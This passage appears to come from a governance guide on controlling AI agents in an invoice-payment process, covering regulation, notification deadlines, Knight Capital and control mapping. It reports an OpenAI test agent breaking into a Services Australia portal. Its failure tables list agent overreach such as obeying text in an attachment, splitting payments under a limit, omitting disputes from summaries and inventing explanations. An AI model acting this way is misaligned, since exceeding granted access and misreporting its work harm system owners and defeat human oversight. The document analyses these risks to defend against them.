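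The most specific government guidance for companies that use agents is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), though it is not binding. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the current version 1.5 dates from May, with an update in June. The framework defines an agent's unauthorised actions as those "outside its permitted scope or authority", which is close to the definition used here. One of its examples is an agent that acts without seeking the human approval that company policy requires.

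Under the framework's four parts, a company should limit the risks before deployment, make named people accountable, put technical controls in place, and prepare the staff who use the agent. The first part includes factors for judging each use, such as whether the agent can change data, whether its actions can be reversed, and how complex the task is. Reading an invoice is low-risk, while changing a bank account number is much riskier because the next payment may be impossible to recover.

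Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, used such factors to limit its agent's authority. It scored each type of request to its internal IT help desk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It has no role in the remaining 10 percent, which include changes to security and permissions. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the method works.

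IMDA also recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow, lists a related control, which is to deny an action if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy exists. Under this control, the invoice agent could not change bank details while the reviewer is on holiday.

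The US standards agency NIST plans more technical guidance. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay is a selection from that catalogue, adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* got its present name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The project includes one overlay for single agents and one for systems of several agents, but both are still only proposed use cases. NIST has published an outline only for predictive AI, so a vendor cannot yet truthfully claim that its agent complies with NIST's agent overlay.

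### Duties of notification

Most notification deadlines begin when the company learns of an incident or classifies it, which can be long after the agent acted.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organizations responsible for personal data | 72 hours | On becoming aware of the breach |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | US-listed companies | 4 business days | On deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material |
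| US bank incident rule (2021) | Banks | 36 hours | On determining that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Essential and important organizations | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | On becoming aware of a significant incident |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after awareness | On classifying an incident as major |
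| OFAC reporting rules | US persons holding blocked property | 10 business days | When the property becomes blocked |

These rules can apply without an outside attacker. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the accidental alteration of personal data through a security failure. If the invoice agent overwrites a sole trader's account number without authorization, the company may have to report a breach, unless the error is unlikely to put the trader at risk. The SEC's definition covers "unauthorized" occurrences on a company's systems, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule in 2023 that accidents can qualify.

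A company usually can't gain time by putting off the decision about whether an incident is reportable. The SEC requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. European data protection authorities consider an organization aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised, and they allow only a short investigation before that point. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. Companies should check whether legislators have adopted that change before relying on either deadline.

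The law is less clear when the evidence of a breach sits in a log that nobody reads. The company might argue that it was not yet aware of the breach, but the authorities expect organizations to have measures for detecting breaches. The unread log could therefore be evidence of poor security under Article 32, even if the 72 hours had not started.

### The Services Australia case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides health statistics to researchers. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test, and the agent lacked some of the safeguards of the company's public models.

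The agent viewed non-public statistics, file names and parts of internal program files, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The case is more useful for what it shows about notice, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament.

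| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

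The 83 days before the email consist of two delays. OpenAI did not know about the incident for up to 54 days, and found it only when it reviewed records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had not noticed it either. After documenting the incident, OpenAI took another 29 days to send the email, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

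A 72-hour deadline that started on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, nearly four weeks before the email. Only earlier detection could have shortened the first 54 days. A deadline that started when OpenAI finished checking the facts might not have shortened the second delay much. Companies can avoid this problem by sending a short early notice and adding details later, as the NIS2 Directive requires.

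OpenAI also sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. This is a reason for the invoice company to keep tested contacts for its bank, main suppliers and regulators. The company should also decide in advance who may send a notice before the investigation is complete.

Most notification duties fall on the organization whose own systems or data are affected, so they fit this case poorly. That organization was Services Australia, which did not know about the incident. OpenAI knew, but Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that Australia currently leaves the decision to disclose such an incident to the AI company. The invoice company would be in OpenAI's position if its agent entered a supplier's portal without permission. It might have no clear duty to warn the supplier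 unless a contract or another law required it.

Australia intends to close this gap. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to disclose such incidents immediately, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The duty does not exist yet, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

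Press accounts differ on whether the agent's access was already illegal. In September, the deputy prime minister thought it might have been. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later reported that the agent had not broken any current law. But the same article says police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question remains undecided.

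### The market access rule and Knight Capital

The closest precedent for a legal duty to put hard limits on an automated system comes from stock trading. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking the orders first, so a faulty trading program could commit a firm to far more than it could pay for before anyone noticed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to stop this.

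The rule requires brokers with access to a market to have controls that:

- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit in total
- block orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they are duplicates
- block orders that fail to meet regulatory requirements that apply before an order is entered
- restrict the trading system to people and accounts that the broker has approved

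The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer can't raise its own limit. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The controls have to be "reasonably designed", so this is still a duty of reasonable care, but the SEC decided that for these risks reasonable care includes an automatic check before the broker sends an order.

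Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, showed in 2012 what could happen when those checks were missing. The SEC's order against it (2013) describes the events. Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to market. The new code reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

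A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the signal activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that should have stopped it and had not retested the old code.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million and needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the market access rule.

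Knight's existing warnings and limits had no effect. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the router. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

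Much of this applies to AI agents. Power Peg resembles access that exceeds authority, because Knight no longer meant to use the function but the router could still run it. The unconnected $2 million limit was as weak as a payment limit that exists only in the invoice agent's prompt. Knight's orders were individually small, so a cap on each order would have done little, whereas a limit on the total would have stopped the router early.

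The analogy is weaker when the unauthorized action looks normal. A computer can compare an order with a price range or a capital limit, but a payment of the usual amount to a fraudster's account may pass every numerical check. To catch it, someone has to find out who owns the account. The company can turn this into a rule by keeping a list of verified accounts that the agent can't edit, but a fraudulent account verified by mistake would still pass.

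*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) tested a version of the market access idea for AI agents. A separate program checks each proposed financial action against the company's limits and approvals, then issues a single-use authorization for exactly that amount and recipient. In simulations, a set-up without independent checks let through all 36 attempted unauthorized transactions. Checks in the same software layer that ran the agent let through 20, and the separate program let through none. All three set-ups allowed the eight legitimate transactions.

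These results don't show how often the method would work in a real company. The test didn't use a live language model, and Gong and colleagues point out that perfect scores are expected when a check is mandatory. They also limit their claim to rules that a program can apply. Their program can check whether a payment has the required approval, but not whether the approver understood what she was approving.

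An AI agent that meets an obstacle may also try something else, as the tests by Jha and colleagues showed, whereas Knight's router did not look for a way around a limit. A broker's orders reach the exchange through a few connections, where the broker can place its checks. The invoice agent can affect a payment through the accounting system, the supplier record or an email to a colleague, so a limit at the bank covers only part of what it can do.

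The invoice company has more time than Knight had. Its agent handles about 19 invoices in 45 minutes, and only a few of those are likely to involve new bank details. A person can phone each of those suppliers, on a number the company already had on file, before any money leaves.

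## Writing control objectives that do not rely on the model's obedience

A compliance team might start with the control objective "the invoice agent does not pay unapproved invoices". The company has no reliable way to make the model follow this objective, and putting it in the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will. The objective also leaves staff without instructions if the agent breaks it. They don't know how soon someone has to notice, who calls the bank, or whether one such payment is an emergency.

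The company can lose money even when the agent complies. If a manager approves a forged invoice by mistake and the agent pays it, the agent has not violated the objective.

### The parts of an objective

A better objective starts from the result the company wants and adds what staff need to enforce, measure and repair it. For payments, it could look like this:

| Part | Question | Objective for payments |
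|---|---|---|
| Result | What must be true, whoever does the work? | The company pays only for what it ordered and received, at the agreed price, into an account that belongs to the supplier |
| Boundary | What enforces this outside the model? | A separate program matches invoice, order and delivery record. Only staff can release a payment. The bank rejects any payment above $50,000 |
| Tolerance | How much deviation does the company allow? | Two completed unauthorized payments and $50,000 of net loss a year |
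| Time to detect | How soon must someone know? | Two working days after the payment |
| Time to correct | How soon must someone act? | A recall request to the bank within two hours of detection |
| Owner | Who answers for the result? | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Evidence | What would convince an auditor? | The matched documents, the name of the person who released the payment, and the log of blocked attempts |

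The figures are the example company's own choices and would differ elsewhere.

The boundary enforces the restriction that the weak objective relied on the model to follow. *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach*, by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends keeping controls, including the mechanism that stops the agent, outside anything the model can write to. The $50,000 limit meets this condition as long as the agent's credentials don't give it access to the bank's settings.

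The detection time determines how many invoices an error can affect. The agent handles 200 invoices a day, so after two working days it may have repeated a mistake on up to 400. A company that checks suppliers' statements only once a month would have to search through about 4,000.

Emett and colleagues recommend that each AI system's owner both have the authority to make necessary changes and answer for the results. Here, the head of accounts payable must be able to suspend the agent without the IT department's permission.

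Evidence is easy to get wrong because the agent produces so much of it. For financial reporting, Emett and colleagues distinguish between a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output and one who redoes the match for some or all of the items. When the manager relies on the AI's output, the company has to keep the prompt, configuration, model version and an explanation of how it chose its samples, but it can keep less when the manager redoes the match. The payment objective uses documents the agent did not write, which also protects the company when the agent's report of its own work is incomplete.

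The company can write its other objectives in the same way.

| Part | Bank-detail changes | Supplier data | Integrity of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Every account number on file belongs to the named supplier | Suppliers' data reach only people who need them to process payments | Staff can reconstruct every payment, and the records match what happened |
| Boundary | The agent can propose a change but not enter one. One employee phones the supplier on a number already on file, and another enters the change | The agent can open only the records for the invoice in hand, and its email tool sends only to addresses on file | The systems write their own logs. The agent can't edit them or mark a delivery as received |
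| Tolerance | No change without a recorded call, and one false account a year despite the call | Three misdirected messages a year, each with one supplier's data at most | 50 payments a year with an incomplete trail, and no altered log entries |
| Time to detect | One working day | One day | One working day |
| Time to correct | Payments to the supplier stop within an hour, and staff restore the old number the same day | The company asks the recipient to delete the message and decides within a day whether to notify anyone | Staff rebuild the trail within five working days |
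| Owner | Supplier records manager | Privacy manager | Financial controller |
| Evidence | The supplier's letter, the record of the call and the names of both employees | Email and access logs | A daily count of payments against log entries, kept where the agent has no access |

The objectives depend on each other. If the agent could record goods that never arrived as received, the matching program would accept the invoice because it matched the false record. The company would then appear to meet its payment objective while paying for missing goods, so the records objective deserves as much attention as the payment objective.

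### A written statement of authority

The boundary can only block unauthorized actions if the company has decided which actions it authorizes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025) notes that the limits on human workers are implicit and rely on the judgment of worker and manager, whereas agents need explicit rules and thresholds, which can be hard to get right.

Companies already do something similar when they decide who may sign contracts and for how much. At a meeting of general counsel described in Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), participants recommended applying the same rigor to agents. Each agent would have a defined scope, a list of systems it may access, a named owner and a point at which it must stop and ask. For the invoice agent, the statement could read:

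| Permitted action | Amount | Counterparty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Up to $50,000 | Approved suppliers | The scan is readable and the order is open |
| Prepare a payment | Up to $50,000, and never more in total than the unpaid value of the order | Approved suppliers with a verified account | Price and delivery match, and nobody disputes the invoice |
| Propose new bank details | None | Existing suppliers | The agent attaches the supplier's letter |
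| Ask for missing information | None | The supplier's address on file | The message contains no other supplier's data |

The total in the second row prevents a problem that a limit on single payments would miss. Suppose an order has $40,000 left unpaid and the supplier sends two invoices for $30,000 each. Each payment would be within the $50,000 limit, but together they would exceed the unpaid balance by $20,000. Chandra, in *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority* (2026), warns that many actions that are each permitted can add up to an exposure that nobody meant to approve. Acciarri and Sullivan, in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (2026), describe a related problem in the handoffs between systems, where a chain of authorized actions can create a risk that no single system's controls would catch.

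The statement must also specify whose instructions count. Suppose a director who may approve up to $200,000 tells the agent to pay an $80,000 invoice. The agent does not gain the director's authority by taking her instruction. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, gives the general rule that user access and agent access are not interchangeable. The director can approve the invoice herself through the usual process, but only the owner can change the agent's statement.

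No list covers every situation. Suppose a supplier writes that it has merged with another company, which will now collect its debts. The agent's statement doesn't mention mergers, and an agent trying to finish its task might decide that paying the new company is close enough to what the statement permits. The company using the agent therefore needs a default rule that any action the statement does not permit is outside the agent's authority. Under this rule, the agent does not prepare the payment and passes the case to a person, with the reason. Asking about an action without taking it is within the agent's authority.

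The person who receives the case can approve a single payment, and the owner can add a new row if such cases keep coming. One approval must not turn into a standing permission. Sure describes an HR agent that retrieves an outdated leave policy and remembers an earlier exception. An invoice agent with memory could similarly treat last year's merger as a precedent. Exceptions should have an end date, and the company should store them where the agent can't extend them.

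If the default rule exists only in the prompt, it still depends on the agent's obedience. The accounting system has to refuse every operation that the statement doesn't list, so that the rule works even if the agent doesn't recognize a situation as new. The agent could still force a new situation into a permitted action, for instance by attaching the merged company's invoice to an old order. Only a check against the delivery record would reveal this.

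Refusing by default delays some payments and gives staff more cases to review. If 5 percent of invoices raise something the statement doesn't foresee, staff receive ten cases a day. The company can manage that, and a late payment is usually easier to fix than one sent to the wrong company. If the share were 40 percent, staff would receive 80 cases a day and would probably start approving them without reading them.

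### Employee-style controls

In September 2026, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argued that companies should govern AI agents by adapting the way they govern employees. According to a summary on the news site PYMNTS, they advise companies to distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do, and to back up written instructions with technical safeguards such as permissions and approval gates.

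To apply this distinction, the team can list everything the agent's credentials allow and cross out everything in the statement of authority. Whatever remains is access without authority. For the invoice agent, that may include overwriting account numbers. The company should remove all such access. If the software can't grant permission to read without permission to edit, the company can give the agent a read-only copy of the records and a form for proposing changes.

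ODSC's *Does Your AI Need a Boss?* reprints the opening of the Debevoise article, which lists controls that large companies have developed over decades for employees. How well these controls transfer to AI models depends on whether they limit what someone can do or influence what someone wants to do.

| Control for employees | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Defined responsibilities | Transfers as the written statement of authority |
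| Technical limits on access | Transfers fully, and the company can make the limits narrower than a clerk would put up with |
| Supervision and required approvals | Transfers if the approver has time and sees the original documents |
| Monitoring of riskier activities | Transfers for actions, less well for reasons |
| Training on company policies | Becomes a prompt or a change to the model, either of which can fail |
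| Mandatory escalation | Needs a trigger outside the agent, because the agent may not report itself |

Many of these controls rely on the threat of dismissal, which doesn't work on an AI model. Mondaq's *When AI Agents Misbehave* (2026) reports law professor Noam Kolt's broader argument that monitoring also becomes impractical when AI agents make decisions at machine speed and people can't interpret them. This is less of a problem with the invoice agent, because it works slowly enough for staff to follow, and they can compare a payment with an order even if they can't explain why the model prepared the payment.

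The company can still withdraw an agent's permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it, or retire it, all of which Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend when an agent exceeds its authority. These controls are corrective because they limit what happens next but do not deter violations. They are also less final than dismissing a clerk, because if the company replaces the invoice agent with another on the same model, the replacement will probably have the same weakness.

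Writers disagree about how far to take the comparison between agents and employees. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025) argues that many techniques for supervising people will work on agents and some will work better. Its author admits that he soon gave a coding agent blanket permission for many commands because he often didn't understand its requests and grew tired of approving them. GRC Report rejects the comparison, arguing that putting an agent on an organization chart only obscures which person is responsible. It would treat an agent built on a vendor's model as third-party software, with checks on the vendor, contractual protections and continued monitoring.

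A company can use both employee-style limits and a vendor contract, because they cover different risks. The limits control what the agent does with an invoice, while the contract can require the vendor to give notice before an update changes the model. Comparing the agent to an employee becomes harmful only when the company counts on it to feel responsible.

### Tolerances for attempts, completed actions and losses

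The company needs separate tolerances for attempts, completed actions and losses, rather than a single tolerance for "violations", because these events call for different responses. If the agent tries to prepare a $70,000 payment and the system blocks it, the company loses nothing and learns something about the agent. If a payment goes to the wrong account, a control has failed.

The tolerance for attempts should tell the owner when the agent has become less reliable than the company assumed. Suppose the owner must review the agent whenever the systems block five or more unauthorized attempts in a quarter. If λ is the expected number of attempts per quarter and they are independent, the probability of reaching that threshold is approximately

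P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

The company processes 12,500 invoices a quarter. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, λ is 1.25 and the probability of reaching the threshold is about 0.9 percent, so false alarms are rare. At 1 in 1,000, λ is 12.5 and the probability is about 99.5 percent, so the owner would almost certainly learn within a quarter that the rate was ten times higher. This assumes that the systems detect every attempt. Attempts may also come in clusters, and one misread template could cause enough of them to reach the threshold in a morning, but that would also be a good reason for a review.

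The company tolerates two completed unauthorized payments a year. If the controls let through an average of two a year, and the cases are independent, the company would exceed that tolerance about one year in three. With an average of one a year, it would exceed it in about 8 percent of years. The controls must therefore be designed for an average well below the tolerance. If there are 50 attempts a year, keeping the average to one means stopping an average of 49.

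The loss tolerance is separate because counting wrong payments doesn't measure their size. Two wrong payments of $40 are a nuisance, but two of $50,000 would total twice the annual tolerance, and the company would have to recover at least half the money to stay within it.

EY similarly recommends setting tolerance bands for normal operation and an alert for when the system leaves them. For automated transactions, Emett and colleagues suggest tracking the share of automatic postings within tolerance, how long exceptions wait, and how often staff reverse or override the system. A rise in reversals can warn the company before losses reach its limit.

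Emett and colleagues also suggest that the definition of a "control failure" may need to change because generative AI is probabilistic. They expect organizations to replace a single pass-or-fail test with acceptable ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and how fast the model changes. They present this as a prediction, and the guidance doesn't propose a new definition.

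The idea suits controls whose results vary, such as a second AI model that reviews the invoice agent's matches. That model will miss some errors, so the company has to decide how many misses make it inadequate. The idea is poorly suited to the bank's limit, because if a $60,000 payment gets through a $50,000 limit, that control has failed, however good the other measures look. Companies should also avoid combining the ranges into one score, because excellent accuracy would hide leaked supplier data.

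### Expected attempts and accepted breaches

Staff may treat a tolerance of two unauthorized payments a year as an allowance and investigate only after it has been used up. Regulators or a court might also read a carelessly written tolerance as a decision to break the law occasionally.

The company can avoid this by keeping its forecasts separate from its decisions. Forecasting that the agent will make about five attempts a year does not permit any of them. The tolerance sets the point at which the company must change its controls, but staff still investigate and correct every known case. After the first wrong payment, the company recalls the money and looks for the cause. The third exceeds the tolerance, so the owner suspends payment preparation and reports to the audit committee.

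An objective of zero unauthorized payments would not by itself make the company safer, and it could make things worse, because an owner who fails as soon as one case is found has a reason not to look. According to the PYMNTS summary, Chandrasekhar and colleagues accept that no framework can eliminate misconduct, but argue that well-designed controls reduce the risk and help a company show that it governed the agent responsibly.

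Some obligations, such as US sanctions, leave no room for an accepted breach. The objective for those should say so and still plan for the agent to get it wrong:

> The company does not pay anyone blocked by US sanctions, and it accepts no breach of this rule. It expects the agent to prepare such a payment at some point. A screening program that the agent cannot change checks every payee and its known owners before the payment system releases any money. If the program is unavailable, or its copy of the sanctions list is more than 24 hours old, the system releases nothing. The legal department receives every match within one hour. If a prohibited payment gets through, the company treats it as a breach, stops all payments to that payee and begins its legal review the same day.

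The only tolerance in this wording is the 24 hours, and it applies to the control. The company allows the list to be slightly out of date, within that limit, because no list is current at every second. A "zero tolerance" policy without the rest of the wording would have the same weakness as the first objective, because it would give staff nothing to enforce and nothing to do after a breach.

### Deciding not to delegate

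If no set of controls the company can afford would meet an objective, the company does not delegate the action to the agent. Sure similarly holds that some actions should never be delegated, and it allows an evaluation to end in approval, restriction or rejection.

Changes of bank details show how the rule works. If the company receives 500 requests a year and phoning a supplier takes 15 minutes, the calls take 125 hours a year. They are worth the time when a single false account can receive a $50,000 payment, so the agent may read the letters and propose the changes.

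An employee still enters the new number after the call. Letting the agent do it would save perhaps two minutes per request, or about 17 hours a year. But the agent would need permission to edit every supplier's account number, and someone would have to compare each new entry with the record of the call, which takes about as long as typing the number in.

The calculation has to include the full cost of the controls from the beginning. Otherwise, the company will approve the agent for its savings and later cut the controls because they are expensive. Understanding AI quotes a 2024 warning by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition may force companies to do this. This pressure is not equal across tasks. Most of the invoice agent's value comes from reading and matching 50,000 invoices, so the company keeps nearly all of that value even if a person types in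 500 account numbers.

When a company decides not to delegate an action, it can test a narrower version against the same objective before giving the whole task back to people. The agent might handle only lower amounts or long-standing suppliers, or propose an action instead of taking it. The company should also be ready to take authority back. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* (2026), an executive at the invoice software company Basware observes that almost every deployment plan he sees describes how an agent's authority will expand, but very few describe how it will shrink. If the invoice agent's error rate rises after a vendor's update, the owner can limit it to proposing matches until it meets the objective again.

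## Mapping where controls can fail in a business process

The objectives for the invoice process depend on controls such as the matching program, the phone call to the supplier and the limit at the bank, and any of these can fail. A process map shows where each control is, what unauthorized actions the agent could take there, and which control comes next if that one fails to stop the action.

### Drawing the map

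The compliance team can draw the map in five steps:

1. Draw the process as it actually runs.
2. Mark every point where the agent reads, decides or acts.
3. List the agent's access at each of those points, including access it never uses.
4. Place each control at the point where it takes effect.
5. Assume that each control in turn has failed, and follow the error forward until another control stops it or the money has gone.

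The company's written procedure is a poor basis for step 1 because it usually leaves out workarounds. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on AI agents in smaller companies, want the map to include exceptions, handovers and decision rules. One way to find these is to follow 30 recent invoices from arrival to bank statement, including some that caused trouble. The team may learn that suppliers email urgent invoices straight to a manager, who pays them through the bank's website, so none of the controls on the invoice mailbox apply to those payments.

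Points where the agent only reads belong on the map because hostile text enters the process there. For the example company, steps 2 and 3 might produce this list:

| Step | What the agent does | Its access there |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Reads emails and attachments | Read and file messages in the invoice mailbox, write to addresses on file |
| Extraction | Decides which text is the amount, the supplier and the order number | Fill in the invoice record |
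| Matching to the order | Decides which order the invoice belongs to | Read the supplier's orders and delivery records, link an invoice to an order |
| Bank-detail change | Proposes a new account number | Read the supplier's record, fill in a change form |
| Approval | Writes a summary for the approver | Add items to the approval queue |
| Payment | Prepares the payment | Create a draft that only staff can release |
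| Posting | Nothing, because the accounting system records the payment | Read the ledger |
| Reconciliation | Answers staff's questions about differences | Read the ledger |

For step 5, COSO's guidance on generative AI recommends asking "What if…" questions and keeping the answers, which auditors can use later. The team can leave rating the severity and likelihood of each failure until afterwards.

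| Step | Possible unauthorized action | Control | How the control can fail | Next control that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The agent obeys text in an attachment and sends out another supplier's prices | The email tool writes only to addresses on file | The fraudster is using a real supplier's mailbox | Staff review the email log the next day, after the data has left |
| Extraction | The agent guesses an unreadable order number | The system rejects numbers that don't belong to the supplier | The guess happens to be another of the supplier's orders | The matching program |
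| Matching to the order | The agent attaches the invoice to the wrong order so that it can finish | The matching program compares amount, order and delivery | The wrong order has the same value and its goods have arrived | The approver, if she sees the invoice itself |
| Bank-detail change | The agent overwrites an account number | Only staff can edit account numbers | A forgotten import tool still accepts the agent's credentials | A daily comparison of changed numbers with recorded phone calls |
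| Approval | The agent submits a disputed invoice and leaves out the dispute | A manager approves each payment | The manager reads only the agent's summary | The employee who releases the payment, if the system shows her open disputes |
| Payment | The agent splits a $70,000 payment in two | The bank rejects payments above $50,000 | Each half is below the limit | The employee who releases payments, if her screen groups them by invoice |
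| Posting | The agent edits an entry to remove a difference | The agent can't write to the ledger | A software upgrade resets its permissions | Reconciliation |
| Reconciliation | The agent invents an explanation for a difference | An employee checks the ledger against a statement sent by the bank | The employee is away and nobody takes over | The supplier's own statement, up to a month later |

Several entries in the last column contain an "if", and each marks a design decision the company still has to make. For example, the employee who releases payments can notice a split payment only if her screen shows it.

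The map also shows how few controls back up the phone call to the supplier. Suppose an employee calls the number in a forged letter instead of the one on file, and a colleague then enters the fraudster's account. The daily comparison passes the change because a call was recorded. The next invoice is genuine, so the approver correctly approves it, and the bank accepts the amount. Reconciliation finds nothing either, because the ledger and the bank statement show the same payment. Only the supplier can tell that the money never arrived, which is how one of the companies in the SEC's 2018 report learned that it had paid a fraudster.

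The company could therefore hold the first payment to any new account for three working days, while the accounting system notifies the supplier's previous contact. Reid and colleagues suggest similar clearance periods for deals between companies' agents. The hold would not help if the fraudster also controlled the supplier's mailbox, but the forged letter alone would no longer be enough to redirect the payment.

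Even when a later control catches an error, the delay can cause problems. In one of COSO's examples, an accounting team used generative AI to estimate monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. A month-end comparison caught the omission, but the team closed its books late and had to make an adjustment the following month.

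### How a control fails

A control can fail in six ways: it is missing, it covers one route but not another, it depends on information the agent supplied, it is overloaded, its owner does not act, or a change has made it obsolete.

A missing control is hard to see because the map shows only existing controls. The table above, for example, has no control for a genuine invoice that the agent files as junk mail. No payment follows, so the payment controls have nothing to check. To catch this, the company would need a separate control that compares the number of messages received with the number of invoices recorded.

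A control can work well on the route its designers expected while another route stays open. A manager who pays urgent invoices through the bank's website, for example, bypasses the invoice-matching program. Controls can also fail when the format of the input changes. COSO describes a system for detecting duplicate supplier records that missed them when staff entered new suppliers in a local currency format. In another example, a tool that extracted contract clauses was accurate on clean documents but much less so on scanned faxes. COSO doesn't identify the companies, so these cases illustrate the problem without showing how common it is.

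If a control depends on information the agent supplied, an error by the agent can disable the control that should catch it. This failure is the easiest to overlook, and the dependency test below is designed to find it.

Overloaded reviewers stop checking carefully. A manager who spends three minutes on each of 200 daily invoices needs ten hours a day to approve them all. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers in this position come to trust the automated output too much, tire of repeated requests, and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work. They recommend capping each reviewer's load and tracking how long each approval takes and how often reviewers overrule the system. When the load exceeds the cap, the company slows the agent down or adds reviewers.

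A control can also detect a problem but the person responsible for it does nothing, as when Knight Capital's staff generally left 97 emails unread. That person may be on holiday or may believe someone else is handling it. In other cases the person who notices lacks the power to respond. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw the agent's access to a tool and undo actions that have not yet taken effect.

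Finally, a control that once worked can become obsolete. In COSO's contract example, the vendor updated its text-recognition software and the tool's accuracy fell. The legal team noticed at a quarterly check and restored the old version within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, such a fault could last almost three months, in which time the example company would process up to 12,500 invoices.

### The dependency test

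For every control on the map, the team should ask who produces its input, who can change its settings, and who keeps its record. If the answer to any of these questions is "the agent", the control is not independent of the agent.

| Control | Input | Settings | Record | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's $50,000 limit | The bank, from the amount it is about to send | The finance director | The bank | Yes |
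| The phone call about new bank details | The supplier, on a number already on file | The supplier records manager | The employee who calls | Yes |
| The matching program | Purchasing and the warehouse, but the agent reads the invoice and picks the order | The IT department | The accounting system | No |
| Approval based on a summary | The agent | The head of accounts payable | The accounting system | No |

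The bank's limit still works when the agent prepares the payment. The agent can't misstate the amount to the bank, because the amount it enters is the amount that would leave the account. Approval based on the agent's summary of an invoice is a weaker control, because the summary can differ from the invoice.

The matching program is a weaker control than it looks. It runs outside the model and the agent can't change its rules, but the agent chooses which order the program compares with the invoice. A successful match therefore shows only that the invoice fits some order from that supplier. The company can fix this by having an ordinary text-recognition program read the order number and amount separately, and by sending the invoice to a person if that reading differs from the agent's.

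A supplier might mistakenly bill a company a second time for order 4302, which the company paid last month. The agent finds that 4302 is closed and attaches the invoice to 4417, an open order for the same amount. The matching program passes it. In its summary, the agent tells the approver that the invoice matches order 4417, the goods have arrived, and $18,400 is due. She is attentive and has plenty of time, but she isn't shown any reference to order 4302, so she approves the payment.

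The company should have the accounting system retrieve the invoice, the order and the delivery record directly from their sources and show them to her side by side. She could then see the wrong order number in a few seconds. The agent's summary can stay on the screen to show her where to look, but she would no longer depend on it.

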